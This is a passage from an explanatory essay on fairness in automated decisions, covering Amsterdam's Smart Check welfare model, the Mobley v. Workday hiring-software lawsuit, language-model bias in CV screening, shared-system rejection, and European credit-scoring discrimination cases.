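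Even a lawful bonus can be individually unfair. When two applicants have equal estimates, the bonus gives the interview to the one with the rarer background. The same problem arose with the two borrowers whose estimates were equal but whose margins of error differed. The rule in *Fairness in Learning* would forbid this unless that applicant really was better. Over many decisions, the bonus looks fairer because it lets the company correct estimates that are too low.

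### Simulated hiring and fraud checks

The exploring algorithm had no fairness goal. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) train an algorithm to pursue several fairness goals at once, along with good performance. It learns a range of policies that balance these goals differently, so the people responsible can choose among them instead of fixing the balance in advance. They measure group and individual fairness over a sliding window of recent decisions, partly because comparing each new person with everyone who came before soon requires too much computation.

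Cimpean and colleagues simulate hiring with applicants drawn from statistics on the Belgian population. The algorithm receives one applicant at a time, along with the team it has hired so far, and decides whether to hire. Each applicant has a score between −1 and 1 for how much they would improve the company, and hiring is the correct decision at 0.5 or above. Because the simulation provides this score even for rejected applicants, the researchers can check equal opportunity directly, which a real employer cannot do. The groups differ by gender and nationality.

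In the fraud simulation, which is based on records of real credit card transactions, the algorithm decides when to ask a customer for extra authentication. Missed fraud costs the card company money, but too many checks drive honest customers away. Being selected for a check is a burden here, and the aim of group fairness is to spread that burden evenly across customers from different continents.

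Cimpean and colleagues report that the algorithm learned fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. They also found that policies that were fair to groups were not necessarily fair to individuals, or the reverse. This fits the example of the 200 applicants, where the cutoff satisfied one standard and the 45% plan satisfied the other.

The hiring experiment is a doubtful test of individual fairness, though. As printed, its formula subtracts the difference in two applicants' chances from the distance between them, then averages the result over all pairs. The algorithm cannot change the distances, so it can improve its score only by making everyone's chances more equal, including those of applicants who have little in common. Dwork and colleagues' condition would let it treat such applicants differently. For fraud, Cimpean and colleagues also compare the decision on each transaction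 with those on its five nearest neighbours, which is closer to the idea of treating similar cases alike.

Cimpean and colleagues also object that the rule of Joseph and colleagues defines merit by the decision maker's reward. If more fraud comes from one continent, the card company may get a higher reward by checking customers from there more often, and the rule would then allow it. An honest customer there would face more checks than an honest customer elsewhere because of what other people had done.

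## Amsterdam's welfare checks: group fairness tested in live use

Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted needless investigations to fall evenly across groups, to protect applicants from the problem that the honest card customer faced. After a correction, the model came close to that on past data, but in live use the gaps reappeared in the opposite direction.

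Dutch officials had reason to be careful. Over six years, the national authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. An algorithm that built risk profiles contributed to the false accusations. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw describe it in a joint investigation, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

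### The model and its errors

A caseworker reads each welfare application in Amsterdam and may pass it to investigators. They can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced, and the investigation may delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

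The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Any application scoring above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

The city defined an error as a flag on an application that did not need investigating. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports calculated four rates for the first version of the model.

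| Rate | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch nationals by the second rate and harder on everyone else by the other three. Amsterdam chose to equalise the third rate because it wanted to share out the burden of needless investigations. It thought the second rate had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups.

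A model can meet the city's standard and still give applicants who need no investigation different chances of being flagged, depending on their group. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the standard exactly, but an applicant who needed no investigation would have a 28% chance of being flagged if she was Dutch and a 37% chance if she was not.

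### Correcting the first version

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

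Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, a comparison that governments rarely make. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 past non-Western files and 45 of 100 Western ones. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a file, and each of the other 40 non-Western files as about 1.19, lowers the non-Western problem rate to 52.5%. Counting Western files with problems for more, and the other Western files for less, raises the Western rate to the same figure. The model is then less likely to treat an input as suspicious merely because it is more common among non-Western applicants.

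Lighthouse Reports found that after reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. The city had not tried to correct any other gap. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The gap between Dutch and other nationals in the second rate, errors among those flagged, also grew substantially.

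Lighthouse Reports describes trade-offs of this kind as mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how many applications need investigating. When groups differ in this way, a model can flag the same share of each group's applications, and be wrong about the same share of those flags, only if it flags different shares of the applications that don't need investigating, unless it makes no wrong flags. But the city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applications, which is the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. A model that flagged 45% of each group's applications, and was wrong about a third of those flags in each group, would equalise all three of these rates.

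### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Both gaps had reversed since the first test.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Internal tests before the pilot had suggested a 20% improvement on caseworkers. The journalists found that in live use the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than a caseworker at picking the right ones. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.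 The joint investigation, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications. The journalists' figures are also limited, because privacy law prevented them from seeing individual records. The city ran their tests and returned totals, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

Calling the gap between men and women "inconclusive" is defensible. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. That is 80 of 800 men and about 98 of 800 women, a difference 1.4 times the typical chance variation. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the difference would be about twice the typical variation and harder to dismiss as chance.

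In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing. The council accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

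### Why equal rates did not last

A model's error rate for a group depends on both the model and who is in the group. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of blameless applicants who have moved often and 5% of those who have not. If 40% of blameless applicants of each sex have moved often, the error rate is 15% for both men and women. If the share of blameless women who have moved often rises to 52% the next year and the men's share stays at 40%, the same model's error rate for women rises to 18%. Blameless women are then 20% more likely than blameless men to be wrongly flagged.

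Amsterdam's training files also differed from its ordinary applications. Investigators had found more than half of the files worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cutoff of 0.56 was therefore too low for live use. A higher cutoff would have produced fewer flags, but the low cutoff does not explain why the bias changed direction. Nobody has established the cause of that change, which may be partly due to chance.

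The city also had a problem that lenders share, because it knew the outcome only for people whom someone had chosen to investigate. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Hilde Weerts (2026), a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, concludes that such records cannot give reliable error rates without further assumptions. The ideal remedy is to check people at random. This is a form of exploration, but it subjects people to investigations, whereas a lender explores by giving people loans. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would uncover about 30 frauds and subject about 970 other people to scrutiny. Some of the data professionals Weerts interviewed added that inspectors see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong.

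### Indirect discrimination, step by step

Dutch equal treatment law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. If Smart Check had used nationality as an input, that would have been direct discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) holds in *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025) that nothing can justify using race, which in law includes ethnic origin, as a factor in a general estimate of who has broken the rules. According to Weerts, leaving such inputs out is broadly enough to avoid direct discrimination, although some scholars argue that using close substitutes for them can also be direct discrimination.

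Indirect discrimination, which Dutch law defines in the same way as the EU directives it implements, involves three steps.

1. There is an apparently neutral rule or practice. Smart Check's inputs and cutoff were the same for everyone.
2. It puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others in a comparable situation. Weerts explains that being selected for a check is itself a disadvantage, even if no penalty follows. A higher average risk score can be enough, even when it does not always lead to a check.
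3. The decision maker has no objective justification. To have one, it must pursue a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means. The harm must be proportionate to the aim, and no less intrusive method may be available.

Error rates matter because of the words "comparable situation" in the second step. A city that flags one group more often can reply that the group's applications contain more mistakes. It can't give that reply when the comparison covers only applicants who needed no investigation. Weerts reports that scholars generally regard this kind of comparison, within groups of similar people, as the closest match to the test used by the EU's Court of Justice. On that reasoning, the fourth rate in the table was a better guide to Amsterdam's legal position than the third, which the city chose. No rate settles the legal question, because a court would still weigh the context.

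The model's accuracy matters at the third step. Preventing unlawful payments is a legitimate aim, but a model that finds no more of them than caseworkers do is hard to defend as suitable, let alone necessary. The city would have had a weak justification for any disadvantage the model caused if the journalists are right about the pilot, and a better one if the city's project page is right.

### What a wrongly flagged applicant could claim

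Even if the pilot had produced the equal rates the city wanted, it could still have flagged a woman with a faultless application. She could not have won a challenge by citing the rate the city chose, but she might have used a different one. A non-Dutch applicant could have cited the 37% and 28% in the earlier example.

She might also have claimed on behalf of a narrower group. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for migration background could still be unfair to women with a migration background, or to such women in certain postcodes. Unfairness to so small a group would be hard to prove. If women with a migration background made up a tenth of the pilot, there would be 160 of them. With a typical error rate of 15%, chance alone would often move their rate by three percentage points in either direction.

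Individual fairness would not have helped her much, because any applicant with identical entries would have received the same score. She would have had to find someone whose entries differed from hers, perhaps in the number of past addresses, and argue that the difference was irrelevant. Discrimination law would have supported her only if the difference was connected to a protected characteristic. Weerts found that Dutch public bodies hardly use measures of individual fairness, whereas all 14 professionals she interviewed look at how often groups are selected and, where possible, at errors.

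The city relied mainly on its staff to protect individual applicants. According to its entry in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. The city therefore denied that it was making automated decisions, which EU law gives people a right to avoid. The first employee could also have cleared a wrongly flagged applicant before anyone asked for her bank statements. But if she was investigated and still got her benefit, she could contest only the delay and the intrusion, because there had been no refusal.

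She could have complained to the city, though few people complain of discrimination. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council, counts 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people from 2021 to 2023. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. This low number is weak evidence that discrimination was rare, because applicants cannot see how the office treated anyone else.

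### The clients' objections and the defenders' reply

The city had sought advice from its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council heard the plan in late 2021 and called for an end to it in March 2022. Its members objected that the model used year of birth, that nobody had proper democratic control over it, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The designers removed age and some other inputs but continued with the project. These changes did not answer the objection about proportionality, which was a good one and resembles the third step of the legal test.

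A stronger right to challenge decisions might not have won the clients' support either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients that uses Smart Check as its example. In that study, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly.

The model's defenders reply that the bias remained after the pilot ended. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that ending the pilot was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Human selection can be worse: Weerts cites checks on Dutch student grants, in which staff picked students with a non-European migration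 background for home visits six times as often as other students.

Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always thought so. The defenders' comparison therefore supports correcting the caseworkers as much as keeping the model. By the time the Pulitzer Center republished the investigation, Amsterdam had postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process several times.

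De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Weerts uses a similar system, for people missing out on a benefit, to illustrate error rates. In that system, overlooking someone who qualifies is a more serious mistake than wrongly flagging someone, which leads a staff member to read a file unnecessarily.

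## Mobley v. Workday: one applicant, more than a hundred rejections

Amsterdam's model served one city, but a private vendor can sell the same hiring software to thousands of employers, and an applicant it scores badly may be rejected by one employer after another. Derek Mobley claims this happened to him. He sued the software company Workday in February 2023, and his case was still before a federal court in San Francisco in December 2026. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

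### The rejections

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's platform, and that all of them rejected him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations, which Judge Rita Lin had to treat as true at that stage. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

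Mobley argues that Workday's tools learned from biased data, and that the personality tests some employers require disadvantage people with depression or anxiety. Although he never had to state his race or age, the software could infer them from his college and his graduation year, 1995. Workday denies discriminating. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said its tools only compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, the tools are not trained to use or even identify protected characteristics, and its customers keep full control of hiring.

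A hundred rejections may be less unusual than they sound. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through the platform and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. But for jobs that attract 50 applicants each, the chance per application is 2%, and about 13% of people would get no offer.

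### The vendor as the employers' agent

Workday's first defence was that it only sells software. The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability cover employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin dismissed Mobley's original complaint in January 2024 but let an amended version go ahead that July. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of a traditional employer's job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in choosing candidates. A spreadsheet does not, so its maker would not become an employer's agent if the employer used it to sort applicants by birthdate.

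Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everybody who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know about the filter. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin pointed out that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday does not find workers for employers.

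This ruling matters to applicants who have been rejected many times, because it treats Workday as the employers' agent, which lets a court consider the rejections together. If Mobley had to sue the employers one by one, each could answer for only one rejection, which shows very little. Some states are also stopping employers from blaming the software. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

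Mobley lost his disparate treatment claims because Lin found nothing to suggest that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Under the case law, a company's knowledge of a disparity is not enough to show intent. He may ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent turns up. For now the case rests mainly on disparate impact, so Mobley has to prove a disparity between groups even though his complaint is about his own treatment.

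Mobley had no group statistics in 2024. Lin accepted his own record as a substitute, comparing it to more than 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics all being rejected by one employer. That was reasonable at a first hearing, where he needed only a plausible claim. But the comparison is imperfect, because a hundred different Black applicants over forty would have different careers and CVs, while Mobley's applications had nearly everything in common. If the software marked him down for an odd job title, he would have received the same run of rejections for a reason unrelated to his race, age or health.

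### The age collective

Four other applicants over forty joined Mobley with similar stories, and he asked to invite more. Under the federal age discrimination law, people with similar claims can sue together in a collective action, but each has to opt in. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed him to notify applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Lin gave that phrase three conditions:

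1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Members of a collective must be "similarly situated". Workday argued that this covered only people who, like Mobley, had applied for many jobs, met the minimum requirements for all of them and been rejected every time. Lin considered the members similar because the software had allegedly made them all compete "on unequal footing", whatever their qualifications. Two people can therefore be similar enough to sue together even if an employer would be right to treat them very differently.

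Lin applied a lenient test because the evidence was incomplete. She expected to examine the evidence more closely later, when Workday could ask her to break up the collective. In July 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also added people to the collective who had been assessed by the AI features of HiredScore, another hiring software company, which Workday had bought in 2024. Employment Law Worldview gives March 7, 2026 as the deadline for joining.

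The age claim could still fail on a point of law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Lin disagrees. In July 2026, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that she had refused to let Workday appeal the question before the case ends. If the appeals court later sides with Workday, the age collective will have no claim, however strong its statistics are.

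### State law and disability

On June 22, 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs also proceed under California's employment discrimination law, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that the company can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. That removes one obstacle for applicants who cannot tell which employer relied on the software.

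Lin also allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, which HR Dive describes as based on asthma and cancer survivorship. Hughes argues that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. If so, an employer might pass over people who have been ill without ever seeing a diagnosis. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

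### The fight over the evidence

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which can cover people who never signed up. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's two filings. Lin has not ruled on either request.

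| Point in dispute | The plaintiffs | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Who rejects applicants | Rejections within hours of applying suggest that software did, without individual human review | Recruiters and managers at each employer decide, so a court would have to look at each job separately |
| Whether there is one system | Applicants face a common system of AI screening | Two companies built the three challenged features on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on |
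| Where a bias would come from | The AI learns what a good applicant looks like from employers' existing workforces and may copy their biases | The tools assess job qualifications, not protected characteristics |
| Who was affected | Black applicants, women, people over forty and people with disabilities | There is no evidence that the software scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the age collective |

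Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not record it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that account is fair, the plaintiffs' case has a serious gap, because they would have no expert evidence of an age disparity or its cause.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting such evidence, though. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of May 29, 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She held that data from Workday's bias tests of its tools was privileged because the company's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask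 Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools itself.

So the absence of age data does not show that the tools are fair to older people. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. But the plaintiffs still bear the burden of proof, and a court cannot infer a disparity from data the plaintiffs do not have.

Workday's strongest point may be that most of the employers mentioned in the applicants' declarations had not switched on a challenged feature. The declarations mention 112 that had and nearly 500 that had not. If Mobley's applications divided the same way, only about 18 in every 100 went to employers using a challenged feature. If one in 13 applications led to an offer, about a quarter of people would by chance get no offer from 18 applications.

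The company also concludes from those declarations that applicants met the same outcomes, rejection or silence, with or without the features. This conclusion is weaker, because most applications fail everywhere and people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections. Testing whether the software made a difference would require comparing the success rates of similar applicants at employers with and without the features, including applicants who never joined the suit.

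Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### A harmed group whose members cannot prove harm

Suppose the plaintiffs obtained the data and found that the software recommended 30% of applicants under forty and 24% of those over forty, with 1,000 people in each group and no difference in qualifications between the groups. That gap is three times the typical chance variation, so it would be good evidence of a disparity. The software would have recommended 240 older applicants, 60 fewer than at the younger group's rate.

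But 760 older applicants did not get a recommendation, and 700 of them would not have got one even without the disparity. The figures do not show who the other 60 are, so any one of the 760 has about an 8% chance of having lost a recommendation because of the disparity. Even an applicant who did lose one might not have got the job. The group can therefore prove harm, even though hardly any of its members can prove that they were injured.

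Lin's 2025 ruling deals with this by separating an order to stop using the tool from damages. For the order, the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which all 1,000 older applicants suffered if the tool was biased. They need not show that they were qualified or would have been hired. But an applicant's qualifications may affect the right to damages. Lin suggested that a trial could first settle liability for the whole collective and then consider damages person by person.

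This does not help anyone whom the software never scored. A person who applied to an employer with the features switched off competed on the same terms as everyone else there. Workday argues that most of the 15,000 cannot show they were scored, which could block even the easier remedy. The customers' records would solve that problem by showing who had a score and what it was.

### The same CV under another name

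A pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's race would be better evidence than a run of rejections, and it is the kind of evidence individual fairness calls for. Researchers can make such pairs by changing the name on a CV, as Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, with more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. They used three language models that convert text into numbers and rank CVs by how closely they match a job. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage every time.

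In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chatbot models score about 361,000 randomised CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, and Black men lower. These differences corresponded to roughly one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired.

The two studies agree about Black men but disagree about women, so the direction of a bias depends on the model and the task. Neither tested Workday's products, and both used models that have since been replaced. They show that matching CVs to job descriptions can reproduce racial bias even when the software isn't given an applicant's race. Finding out whether Workday's tools do this would require tests of those tools, like the ones its lawyers have kept private.

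The size of the second result also matters for Mobley. If a bias cuts someone's chance of an interview from 10% to 8%, 100 applications will lead to about eight interviews instead of ten. Across millions of applicants that is a lot of harm, but it would hardly ever leave an applicant with no interviews after 100 applications. An unbroken run of rejections needs another explanation, such as very competitive jobs, a weak CV or a shared system that gives the same person a low score each time.

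### Rejected by everyone at once

The last of these can happen without any difference between groups. Suppose 500 capable people from group A and 500 capable people from group B apply to the same five employers. Each employer accepts 60% of the capable applicants in each group and wrongly rejects the rest, so each satisfies equal opportunity.

| How the employers screen | Capable people rejected by all five | From group A | From group B |
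|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate systems with unrelated errors | about 10 | 5 | 5 |
| One shared system with one cutoff | 400 | 200 | 200 |

An auditor who checked one employer at a time would find the same rates in both rows. Individual fairness, applied the same way, would not distinguish the rows either, since each employer rejects 400 people who are as good as those it accepts. The difference appears only when someone follows the applicants across employers. With separate systems, 99% of applicants get at least one acceptance, while with the shared system 600 get five each and 400 get none.

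In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measure this by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, that is 40% divided by about 1%, or about 39. They trained models on standard datasets from fairness research and found that sharing training data reliably made failures fall on the same people. The effect was generally greater for individuals than for groups, so comparing groups would miss part of it. Results were mixed for models adapted from the same large model, because they depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

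*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, and found people whom every available system got wrong. When a system improved, it mostly helped people whom some other system already handled correctly. None of the datasets came from hiring. The systems also came from competing companies, so a single vendor's tool used by many employers might produce more shared errors than the study found.

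The five-employer example exaggerates the effect because nobody can take five jobs, so some employers would go back to their lists after their favourites turned them down. That would help people just below the cutoff more than those at the bottom. And if Workday is right that its features differ and that each customer sets them up separately, its employers are closer to the first row of the table than the second. That would also weaken the plaintiffs' case, which depends on a common system.

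### Whether consistent rejection is a wrong

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by one firm does not usually wrong anybody. A manager who rejects a résumé because of its typeface makes a silly choice, but the applicant can apply elsewhere. The moral problem arises when the same arbitrary rule, or several rules learned from the same data, shuts the same person out of a broad range of opportunities. On this view, Mobley could have a serious moral complaint even if the software rejected white applicants just as often.

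An accurate test should give the same answer everywhere. If an applicant lacks a licence that the job requires, 100 employers can reject her for it without wronging her. But no score is perfectly accurate, and a shared system repeats its mistakes. With separate systems, the next employer may correctly assess a capable applicant whom the first one misjudged. She loses that chance when they all use the same score, even though no single employer treats her worse than before. Employers could restore some of that chance by interviewing a few low-scoring applicants at random.

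American discrimination law mostly does not recognise this complaint, because it requires either a difference between groups or a discriminatory motive. Even the plaintiffs in *Teal* had to show a gap in pass rates. If Workday's tools rejected every group at the same rate, Mobley's race and age claims would fail, even if the software had kept him out of many good jobs.

The Americans with Disabilities Act goes further. It covers selection criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability", as well as those that screen out a class, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. An applicant who could show that a personality test screened him out because of his depression might succeed without comparing rejection rates across groups. He would still have to connect the rejection to his disability, which someone rejected by the software because of a typeface could not do.

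The Fair Credit Reporting Act may help applicants whatever their race or age. In January 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, job seekers sued another hiring platform, Eightfold AI, arguing that the profiles it used to rank them were in effect credit reports. If a court agrees, applicants would have a right to see the data and have errors corrected. That would help someone whom every employer rejects because of a wrong date in a file, but not someone whose file is correct and whom the software undervalues.

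## Credit refused by score in Europe: Svea Ekonomi, SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet

The plaintiffs suing Workday have to infer from rejections what its software does with age and race. A Finnish case required less inference because the scoring system explicitly awarded points for sex and mother tongue.

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who lived in a sparsely populated rural area and wanted to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it didn't have to justify the refusal. It then said that it had relied on a statistical rating, which does not consider the individual applicant's creditworthiness, and agreed that this might seem unfair to him. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated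 for more than a year and took the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

### Points for sex, language, age and address

Svea had found no missed payments in its own records or the credit register, and it did not ask about the man's income or finances. The decision therefore depended on a score built from population statistics. The system calculated the share of each group with poor credit records and gave fewer points to groups where that share was larger. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got his loan if he had been a woman or had grown up speaking Swedish.

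The tribunal ruled on 21 March 2018, the date given in the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, set out its reasoning. The tribunal accepted that a lender may assess creditworthiness and try to make a profit. But it took creditworthiness to mean "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A lender could not take a model of how other people behave and decide on an applicant solely from that. The tribunal also examined the four inputs one by one:

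- EU law already barred financial firms from using sex as an actuarial factor.
- First language in effect sorted applicants along ethnic lines, and people whose first language was neither Finnish nor Swedish did worse still.
- Svea had not shown that general data about an area proves anything about one resident's ability to repay.
- Age might be relevant when assessing young people, but not in the way Svea had used it.

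AlgorithmWatch reports the third point more strongly, as a finding that nobody could deduce ability to repay from an address, even with statistical methods. That general claim is hard to defend, since default rates may well differ between districts. It is safer to say that Svea had not proved its assumption.

The tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*. It ordered Svea to stop and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. Svea announced an appeal but never filed one. The order covered the scoring practice as well as the one refusal, so it also protected people who applied later. Svea's country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish outlet MTV Uutiset that other companies very commonly used similar scoring. The ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, had the same impression and planned to examine those companies.

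Svea's method violated individual fairness, because two applicants with the same finances could get different answers if one was a man and the other a woman, and group fairness, because men had a lower chance of approval. The tribunal did not need to compare approval rates. It was enough that a protected characteristic had counted against this applicant, even though he belonged to Finland's language majority. In a statement published by Equinet, Pimiä concluded that "anybody can be discriminated against", which is close to what the U.S. Supreme Court later held in *Ames*.

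### Accurate averages that were still unlawful

Svea's statistics may have been correct, since AlgorithmWatch states as fact that men default more often than women. But courts on both sides of the Atlantic have stopped institutions from charging people according to true averages for their sex.

The leading American case is *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more. The department required its female employees to pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary. Ignoring interest, that matches the extra cost if women draw a pension for a little over 17 years and men for 15.

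The Supreme Court held that the department had violated Title VII, even though nobody disputed the averages. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that even a true generalisation about a class is an "insufficient reason for disqualifying an individual to whom the generalization does not apply". Many women die younger than the average man, and a woman who did so had taken home less pay throughout her career and got nothing extra in return.

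The department replied that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidise women's pensions. Stevens answered that insurance always involves such subsidies. People who smoke and drink to excess may subsidise the pensions of those with more moderate habits, and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. He also rejected a disparate-impact claim by men against equal contributions, since almost any neutral rule affects some group more than another.

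Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented on this point, thought that reliable group statistics were acceptable where no individual test exists. In his view, an employer may not assume that a woman is too weak for heavy labour, because she can disprove it by lifting something, but she cannot disprove an estimate of her lifespan until long after the pension fund has had to set her contributions. A borrower likewise can prove that she will repay only by repaying. A refused borrower never gets that chance, so in this respect she is worse off than a pensioner.

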